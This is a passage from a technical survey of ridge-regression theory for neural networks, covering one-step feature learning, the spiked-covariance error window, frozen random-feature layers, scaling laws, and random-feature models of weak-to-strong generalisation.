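### Less bias, more variance

Take the spiked covariance Σ = I + s·vvᵀ with s = 10 and five dimensions per sample (q = 5). Let w* have length 1 and a squared cosine of A² = 0.25 with the spike v, and let σ² = 1. At λ = 5.5, plain ridge regression recovers on average 52% of the target's weight along the spike and 9% elsewhere. A step with ζ = 10 gives m = 1.41, which raises these shares to 74% and 13%. The interpolating solution recovers 73% and 20%. Ridge regression followed by inflation therefore recovers about as much along the spike as interpolation does, but much less in the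 other directions, which mostly carry noise.

Inflation multiplies the variance by m². In this example the variance rises from 0.10 to 0.19 and the squared bias falls from 1.24 to 0.76, so the test error drops from 1.34 to 0.95. This is also lower than the error of plain ridge at its best λ, which is 1.08 at λ = 0.6. The optimal λ is much larger with learned features than without them, because inflation offsets part of the shrinkage.

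### The signal-to-noise window

The test error of mŵ is a quadratic function of m, and its slope at m = 1 is 2(E − t), where E is the error of plain ridge regression. A little inflation therefore lowers the error exactly when E < t. For the spiked covariance at λ = 0, this condition becomes

A²/σ² > (q + s)²/[s(1 + s)(q − 1)²].

The ratio A²/σ² acts as a signal-to-noise ratio for the part of the target that lies along the spike. A second condition,

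A²/σ² < (q + s)³/[s(1 + s)(q − 1)³],

ensures that a small positive ridge beats no ridge, so that there is some shrinkage for inflation to correct. Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that if both hold, some choice of λ and ζ gives a lower error than every plain ridge λ ≥ 0.

At q = 5 and s = 10, the window runs from 0.13 to 0.48. As the spike grows, the lower end falls to 1/(q − 1)², which is 0.06 here, and the upper end grows without limit. The example above has a ratio of 0.25, which lies inside the window. Bhandarkar and Hanin simulated this case with d = 5,000 and n = 1,000, averaging over 100 training sets, alongside the predicted error curves.

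The window is sufficient but not necessary, as the limiting formulas show for q = 5, s = 10, σ² = 1 and ζ = 10:

| A²/σ² | Inside the window? | Best plain ridge, λ ≥ 0 | Best ridge on learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | yes | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| 1 | no | 1.23 | 1.20 |

In fact the lower end is not a real boundary. It comes from testing E < t at λ = 0, but the relevant place to test is the best plain ridge. If that ridge is positive, the derivative of E with respect to κ is zero there, and inserting this into the error formula gives

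t − E = κ·s(1 + s)²A²/(1 + s + κ)³.

This is positive for every spike that has any alignment with the target, so a small enough step always improves on the best plain ridge, even far below the window. The gain can be negligible. For a weak spike with s = 0.25, a target along it and σ² = 1, the best error falls only from 1.061 to 1.059. Too large a step can also raise the error. With s = 20 and a ratio of 0.0049, another case that Bhandarkar and Hanin simulated, ζ = 10 raises the best error from 0.91 to 0.92.

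Above the window, learned features do better partly because the comparison excludes negative ridges. In the last row of the table, plain ridge regression with λ = −0.54 reaches 1.17, lower than the 1.20 from learned features.

This benefit also doesn't require a network. One can fit ridge regression, multiply its predictions by a constant and tune the constant on held-out data. This gives an error of 0.80 in the middle row of the table. The gradient step sets the constant by its own formula, and no step size brings the error below about 0.92. Jake Freeman had already shown in 2025 that scaling up the interpolating solution can lower its error when the covariance is uneven and d is much larger than n.

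### No advantage without an aligned spike

With Σ = I, or with a spike perpendicular to the target, the formula above gives t − E = 0 at the best λ for plain ridge regression, so a little inflation does not change the test error to first order. Bhandarkar and Hanin prove the stronger statement that no combination of λ and ζ beats plain ridge regression with λ = σ²q.

For Σ = I, this also follows from Dicker's result on the worst-case error of ridge regression. The inflated predictor has the same error for every direction of w*, so this error is its worst-case error and cannot be smaller. A perpendicular spike gives the same formulas because the target has no component along it.

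When Σ = I, ridge regression shrinks the weights so that it recovers the same fraction of the target in every direction, and λ alone can set that fraction. With an aligned spike, it recovers a larger fraction of one part of the target than of the other. A single λ cannot set both fractions well, but the factor m provides a second adjustment.

### One step in a nonlinear network

In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) found an advantage even for isotropic inputs. They studied a two-layer network with a nonlinear activation, in the limit where n, d and N grow in proportion. They trained the first layer with one gradient step, then refit the last layer by ridge regression on n new samples.

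The gradient is again close to a rank-one matrix built from Xᵀy. If the step is large enough, one singular value of the first-layer weights separates from the rest, and its singular vector aligns with the linear part of the target. Suppose n = d = N, the target is linear and noiseless with unit variance, and the activation's linear coefficient is 1. The singular value then separates once the step size exceeds about 0.7. At a step size of 2, the squared cosine between its singular vector and the target direction is 0.44.

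Ba and colleagues prove that if the step size stays fixed as N grows, the step lowers the test error at every ridge λ > 0 and every ratio of n, d and N. They assume that the activation is odd, that the target depends on the input through one direction, and that both have a linear part.

This is consistent with the negative theorem for linear networks because the set-ups differ in two ways. Ba and colleagues compare the trained features with random features of the same finite width, which have extra variance, and they prove that the gain vanishes as N/d goes to infinity. Bhandarkar and Hanin start from that limit. Ba and colleagues also refit the last layer on new data, so the learned direction adds information that is not in the second sample.

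New data can matter a lot. For example, in a very wide linear network with Σ = I, q = 2, σ² = 0.5 and a very large step, the first sample supplies the direction b, which captures a quarter of the target's variance. Ridge regression on a second sample of the same size then fits that part almost perfectly, leaving only the rest to fit. With the best λ, the error is 0.55, compared with 0.71 for plain ridge regression on one sample. But plain ridge regression on both samples together has an even lower error, 0.50.

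With fixed step sizes, the trained network also remains essentially linear. Ba and colleagues prove that, after any fixed number of steps, its features give the same ridge error as linear features with independent noise added. The network therefore cannot learn the nonlinear part of the target. When n is proportional to d, neither can ridge regression with the initial random features or with a broad class of kernels.

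With a step size proportional to √N, the test error can fall below this limit, because the neurons move far enough to apply their nonlinearity along the learned direction. When both the activation and the target use the error function erf, the test error is at most of order d/n, so it vanishes as n/d grows. If both use tanh, the error falls below the kernel limit once n/d is large enough. These results are upper bounds, not exact formulas, and they depend on the activation matching the target well.

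### Larger steps and a second step

Later work covered the step sizes between these two. For a step of order N^α, Moniri and three colleagues showed in 2024 that the errors change behaviour at α = 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on towards 1/2. At each threshold, the features capture a polynomial component of the target of higher degree. Cui and colleagues described the network after one step as a random features model with an added spike, which gives formulas for the test error.

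When n is proportional to d, each of these steps learns only one direction, and only if the target has a linear part. For example, the target (uᵀx)² − 1, where u is a unit vector, has no linear part. Its gradient signal is too weak at this sample size, and a single step needs on the order of d² samples to find u.

Moniri and Hassani (2026) analyse a second step in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*. If the two step sizes are of order N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the second step can add ⌊α₂/(1/2 − α₁)⌋ new directions to the first-layer weights. For example, α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.45 give two new directions.

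Whether these directions help depends on which batch the second step uses. On a new batch, the network still learns only targets with a linear part. If it reuses the first batch, it can also find the direction of a target with no linear part, for suitable step sizes. This happens because the weights after the first step depend on that batch's labels, so the second gradient contains products of labels that would be absent with a new batch.

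Refitting the last layer also leaves out part of ordinary training. During the step, the hidden layers' gradients depend on a last layer that is still random, whereas when all layers train together, the last layer grows and changes those gradients. The gain that Bhandarkar and Hanin find applies only to fits with an explicit ridge, because inflation disappears at the ridgeless solution, which a linear network reaches when trained from small weights to zero loss. They leave open whether the features after one step predict how a network generalises after many steps.

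## What can these formulas say about nonlinear networks?

Practical networks apply a nonlinear function after each layer and train all their weights, so the regression formulas do not describe them directly. The formulas apply, exactly or nearly, when a network is so wide that its features hardly change during training, when its hidden layers stay at their random initial values, or when only the last layer of a trained network is refit. Researchers disagree about how much the formulas explain beyond these cases.

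### Very wide networks

Let u be the vector of a network's predictions on the n training inputs. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, with time in the same units as before, the chain rule gives

du/dt = H(y − u)/n, with Hᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ; θ)ᵀ∇f(xⱼ; θ).

H is the neural tangent kernel evaluated on the training inputs. The equation holds for any architecture, but H usually changes with the weights θ. If H kept its initial value, the equation would be linear, and the training error along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h would decay as e^(−ht/n). The network would then perform kernel regression, and its test error would follow from the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of the kernel.

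H can stay nearly constant during training if the network is wide. Suppose the network has one hidden layer of N units, f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼᵀx). The derivative of f with respect to each unit's weights is of order 1/√N, so training moves those weights by order 1/√N. Each unit then changes the output by about 1/N, and together the N units change it by order 1, which is enough to fit the labels. But H is an average over the units, and each unit's contribution changes only by order 1/√N, which is 1% for N = 10,000. Liao and Mahoney review results that extend this to deep networks whose layers are much wider than n and d. They also give a recursion that builds the kernel layer by layer from the activation functions, so computing it requires no training.

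The argument depends on the factor 1/√N. If the output has a factor 1/N instead, each unit's weights must move by order 1 to fit the labels, and the kernel changes during training no matter how wide the network is. Experiments with ReLU networks by Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues showed that finite width also limits the approximation.

### Frozen nonlinear layers

When the hidden layers stay frozen, a nonlinear layer acts like a linear layer with added noise:

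φ(Wx) ≈ μ₀ + μ₁Wx + μ⋆ξ.

Here φ acts on each entry, the rows of W are random vectors of length 1, the inputs have covariance I, and ξ is standard Gaussian noise, independent of x and between units. With z a standard Gaussian number, the coefficients are

μ₀ = 𝔼[φ(z)], μ₁ = 𝔼[zφ(z)], μ⋆² = 𝔼[φ(z)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

μ₀ + μ₁z is the best linear approximation to φ(z), and μ⋆² is the mean square of the remainder. The ReLU function max(z, 0) has μ₀ = 0.40, μ₁ = 0.50 and μ⋆ = 0.30, and tanh has μ₀ = 0, μ₁ = 0.61 and μ⋆ = 0.17.

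The remainder on the left-hand side is a fixed function of x, but it behaves like noise because the remainders of different units are almost uncorrelated. The covariance of two units' activations is a power series in ρ, the cosine between their weight vectors. The first term, μ₁²ρ, comes from the linear part. Random weight vectors in d dimensions have ρ of order 1/√d, so the remainders contribute only terms of order 1/d. The covariance matrix of the activations is therefore close to μ₁²WWᵀ + μ⋆²I, apart from one direction that all units share, which is absent for odd activations. If Gaussian universality holds, this matrix and the activations' covariance with the target determine the test error.

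For deep networks, the same replacement applies layer by layer. Schröder, Cui and colleagues proved the resulting formula in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) for ridge regression when the target is a random linear function of the same frozen activations. They conjecture that universality also holds for other targets and for any convex loss. Their simulations of ridge regression with 500 input dimensions and of logistic regression with 1,200 support the conjecture.

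They also found that the activation function determines how depth affects double descent. With hidden layers of width 4d, the error can peak at n = d and again at n = 4d. Under tanh, signals shrink from layer to layer, so the later layers become nearly linear, and the peak at n = 4d fades with depth. Under a clipped linear function that amplifies its input, the peak at n = d fades with depth instead.

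For a very wide layer, the added noise turns into a ridge. Suppose that n and d are of similar size and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d. Liao and Mahoney prove that the kernel matrix is then close to μ₁²XXᵀ/d + μ⋆²I, plus a constant in every entry, which only fits an intercept. The term μ⋆²I enters the kernel matrix exactly as a ridge does. Interpolating the labels with the nonlinear features therefore gives the same predictions as linear ridge regression with

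λ = q·μ⋆²/μ₁².

In the earlier example with Σ = I, q = 2, |w*| = 1 and σ² = 0.5, ridgeless regression has an error of 1.00, and the best ridge, λ = 1, gives 0.707. A wide frozen ReLU layer with no explicit ridge has an implicit ridge of λ = 0.73 and an error of 0.71. A tanh layer has an implicit ridge of λ = 0.15 and an error of 0.83.

So a nonlinearity can lower the test error even when the network learns nothing nonlinear. Adding frozen layers increases the implied ridge. If each activation has mean zero and variance 1, each layer multiplies the linear part's share of the variance by μ₁², which is 0.73 for a rescaled ReLU. After ten layers the share is 4.5%, the implied ridge is about 42, and the error in the example rises to 0.96, barely better than predicting zero. Liao and Mahoney call this the curse of depth. They note that it applies to random weights and unstructured inputs, and that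 a deeper random network can separate the classes in a mixture of Gaussians better than a shallow one.

### Refitting the last layer of a trained network

If a network has already been through training, its hidden layers are a fixed feature map, and refitting the last layer is ridge regression on those features. Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*, prove an error formula for this setting. Let Σ be the covariance of the features, w* the weights of the best linear predictor, and ν the variance of the part of the target that no linear function of the features can express. Their formula is then equivalent to

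E = (bias² + ν + σ²γ)/(1 − γ),

with κ, γ and the squared bias as for ordinary ridge regression. The inexpressible part counts as error itself and also acts as label noise during the fit.

The theorem covers any feature map that does not amplify small changes in its input too strongly, provided the inputs are Gaussian or concentrate in a similar way. This includes networks with structured weights, such as random networks whose weight covariances match those of a trained network. The formula's error is of order n^(−1/2) for a fixed ridge. In experiments, the formula also described the learning curves of some networks trained by gradient descent, but only in the lazy regime.

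The regression needs samples that were not used to train the features. Otherwise the feature map depends on every sample, and the leave-one-out argument no longer holds. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt's tests on pretrained image classifiers met this condition because the networks had learned their features from other images.

### Double descent and power laws

Liao and Mahoney also give the error of a network with one frozen nonlinear layer of width N. They treat the training data as fixed, so only the hidden weights are random, and the hidden units play the role of samples in ridge regression. Without a ridge, the formula diverges at N = n for every activation function and data set, unless the test inputs are too close to the training inputs. They compared the formula with ReLU networks on 1,024 images of the digits 1 and 2. The measured error peaked at N = n with a small ridge, as predicted, and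 the peak nearly vanished when the ridge was 10,000 times larger.

The test loss of large trained networks often falls as a power of the number of samples or parameters. The regression formulas also produce power laws, such as E ~ n^(−2α·min(r, 1)) for noise-free labels, where α is the decay exponent of the covariance eigenvalues and r is the source exponent of the target. But if α and r are free, this formula can produce any positive exponent, so observing a power law does not test the theory. Testing it requires estimating α and r separately and predicting the exponent from them. Wei and colleagues did this for fixed network features, with good results.

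Two models can also have the same error curve when only one of them learns features. For example, to first order in n/N, linear networks with frozen hidden layers have the same test error as Bayesian linear networks that train every layer and do learn features. If a network's test error matches a fixed-feature formula, that is therefore weak evidence that its features stayed fixed.

### When the features change

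The formulas take the covariance Σ as an input, but in a trained network Σ results from training. So the formulas explain why the pretrained features in the experiments of Wei and colleagues need less data, but don't predict that training would produce such features.

Feature learning can also change the exponent of a scaling law, as Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan showed in a solvable model in 2024. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's later theory of deep linear networks, it speeds up the decay only for rough targets, those with r < 1/2. A kernel calculation in this model therefore gives the right exponent for smooth targets but predicts too slow a decay for rough ones.

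The gap is much larger for targets that depend on only a few directions of the input. For example, the inputs might be spread evenly over a sphere in d = 100 dimensions, and the target might be a degree-four polynomial in a single direction u, with its lower-degree parts removed. A kernel that depends only on the inner product of two inputs gives all 4.4 million independent functions of degree four the same eigenvalue, so kernel regression recovers the same fraction of each. The fractions recovered across all eigenfunctions sum to df₁, which is smaller than n. With n = 100,000 samples, the fit therefore recovers at most 2.3% of the target, and its squared bias is at least 95% of the target's variance. A network that had found u would only need to fit a polynomial in one variable, which has five coefficients.

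Finding u can be hard too. For a quadratic target, a single gradient step needs about as many samples as kernel regression, but a second step on the same batch can find u with far fewer. The fixed-feature formulas cannot account for this difference, because the kernel before the first step is the same in both cases.

### Other losses and dependent samples

The derivations use the closed-form solution of ridge regression. Language models are trained with the cross-entropy loss, which has no such solution. The conjecture of Schröder and colleagues covers convex losses such as the logistic loss, but only when the hidden layers are frozen.

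The assumption that samples are independent is harder to relax. Suppose that d = 90 and that 1,000 samples consist of 100 different Gaussian inputs, each repeated ten times with fresh label noise of variance σ². The formula for 1,000 independent samples gives an error of 0.099σ² for least squares. But averaging the repeats leaves only 100 inputs with noise variance σ²/10, so the actual error is (σ²/10) · 90/9 = σ², about ten times as much. Exact repeats are an extreme case, but neighbouring words of a document also share most of their context, so a million words carry less information than a million independent samples.

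### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Researchers in AI safety ask whether people will be able to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied a stand-in for this problem by fine-tuning a pretrained GPT-4 model, the student, on labels from a much weaker GPT-2 model, the teacher. The student outperformed the teacher. Two papers from 2026 use deterministic equivalents to study this effect, which is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

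Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, model both teacher and student as random features models. The teacher learns from n samples with true, noisy labels. The student sees only new inputs with the teacher's predictions as labels, and its error counts against the true target. Let fₖ = ηₖ/(ηₖ + κ) be the fraction of the true weight that the teacher recovers along direction k. If both models are very wide and the student has unlimited inputs and a ridge λₛ, it recovers a fraction gₖ = ηₖ/(ηₖ + λₛ) of the teacher's weight, and the error formula simplifies to

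E_student = Σₖ ηₖ(w*ₖ)²(1 − fₖgₖ)² + (σ² + E_teacher)·(1/n) Σₖ fₖ²gₖ².

The first sum is the squared bias and the second term is the variance. With λₛ = 0, every gₖ is 1 and the student copies the teacher exactly. A positive λₛ increases the bias but shrinks the errors that the student inherits from the teacher in the weak directions.

In the earlier example, n = 100, ten strong directions of variance 10 contain the whole signal, and a thousand weak directions have variance 0.1. The teacher interpolates its labels, and the noise variance is 1.

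| Student ridge λₛ | Squared bias | Variance | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (copies the teacher) | 0.083 | 0.214 | 0.297 |
| 0.15 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 0.230 |
| 1 | 0.301 | 0.089 | 0.391 |

The best ridge regression on the 100 true labels has an error of 0.293, so here the student also beats a well-tuned teacher. It can do this because its additional inputs show which directions are weak.

For power-law spectra, a student's error can fall with n at a faster rate than its teacher's. An interpolating teacher's error does not fall with n, because its noise term stays near σ²(α − 1). A student that learns only K directions has a noise error of about σ²K/n from the teacher's labels and a squared bias of order K^(−2αm), where m = min(r, 1). With the best K, the student's error is of order n^(−2αm/(1 + 2αm)), the same rate as optimally tuned ridge regression on true labels.

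Wu and colleagues prove that no student can improve on the exponent of an optimally tuned teacher, and that a student can improve on a teacher's exponent only if the teacher fits more directions than the student. If label noise dominates the teacher's error and the teacher is badly tuned, a suitable student always improves the exponent. A student can also improve it without label noise, but only if w* has finite length and the student is wider than the teacher. The teacher's error then comes mainly from its random hidden layer, and the student suppresses part of that error.

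The theorem bounds the absolute gap between the formula and the true error, so it guarantees little when the true error tends to zero quickly. A bound on the relative gap is conjectured. The formula matched simulations with 20,000-dimensional Gaussian data, and it also matched the test error of nonlinear random features on synthetic data and handwritten digits.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies the case with no noise and unlimited data. The teacher has N frozen random units and learns the true target, so its error comes only from its finite width. The student is infinitely wide and trains on the teacher's predictions by gradient flow, stopped at time τ.

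The formula has the same structure as before. The effective ridge κ solves df₁(κ) = N, as in a bottlenecked network, and the student's fraction is now gₖ = 1 − e^(−ηₖτ). Write vₖ for the target's coefficient along the k-th eigenfunction, and scale the target so that Σₖ vₖ² = 1. The teacher's error is Σₖ vₖ²(1 − fₖ), and the student's squared bias is Σₖ vₖ²(1 − fₖgₖ)². Since gₖ is at most 1, this bias is at least Σₖ vₖ²(1 − fₖ)². The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so

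E_student ≥ (E_teacher)².

If the teacher misses 10% of the target's variance, the student must miss at least 1%.

For inputs on a sphere, ReLU units and a target made of a single polynomial degree ℓ, the teacher's error is of order d^ℓ/N when N is much larger than d^ℓ. Oliveira and Paquette show that a student whose training stops at the right time can reach an error of order (d^ℓ/N)², the square of the teacher's. The student learns functions of degree ℓ early and only much later starts to copy the teacher's mistakes, which lie mostly in higher degrees.

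The student improves less on the teacher when the target mixes degrees. Suppose N = d³ and the target is quadratic except for a degree-four part with variance of order 1/d. The teacher cannot represent that part, so both errors are of order 1/d and the student improves by at most a constant factor. With N = d⁵ and a degree-four part of order d^(−5), the teacher can represent the whole target and its error is of order d^(−3). The best student reaches d^(−5) instead of the d^(−6) that the bound allows, because by the time it has learned the degree-four part it has also learned some of the teacher's errors on the quadratic part. All these statements assume Gaussian universality for ReLU features, which Oliveira and Paquette support with simulations but do not prove.

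Neither paper shows that the same mechanism operates in language models. In their models, the teacher and student have the same kind of features and differ only in width, data and regularisation, whereas GPT-4 has knowledge from pretraining that GPT-2 lacks. The student also outperforms the teacher by fitting the teacher's labels less closely, either through its ridge or by stopping early.

Whether the student corrects a teacher's mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. In the example with λₛ = 0.15, the student copies 97% of the variance of any teacher error along the strong directions and only 16% along the weak ones, so it keeps systematic errors and filters out scattered ones. If human supervisors make consistent mistakes about things that a model represents strongly, these results give no reason to expect the model to correct them.

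### Do insights from linear networks carry over?

Linear networks are also used to model how training arrives at one solution among many, and there is more doubt about whether these results carry over to nonlinear networks. In their 2025 survey of gradient flow in deep linear networks, Wendin and Altafini write that it is not yet understood whether any insight into generalisation transfers to the nonlinear case. One reason is that the function a ReLU network computes depends on which hidden units are active, so the training equations vary with the batch of inputs and lose their compact form.

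Their other reason comes from linear networks themselves. A popular explanation of good generalisation is that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, in this case weight matrices of low rank. Wendin and Altafini simulated a five-layer linear network with four outputs. When the initial weights were small, each trained layer had only as many large singular values as there were outputs. When they were larger, the layers could have more singular values of similar size. The tendency towards low rank therefore depends on the size of the initial weights, and they question its value as a general principle.

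Defenders of linear models can reply that they claim only that such models isolate single mechanisms and set a minimum test for any theory. The objection also doesn't apply to refitting the last layer, where the formula needs the features but not how training found them. A fixed-feature prediction is useful even when it fails, because the gap between the predicted and measured error shows how much feature learning contributed. Wendin and Altafini themselves grant that linear networks are instructive about optimisation, since their loss has many degenerate critical points, which also occur in networks with activations.

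The simulations of Chatterji and Long suggest that only some of the results transfer to nonlinear networks. Their ReLU networks shared the linear networks' sensitivity to the initial scale of the first layer, but not their sensitivity to the initial scale of the last layer.
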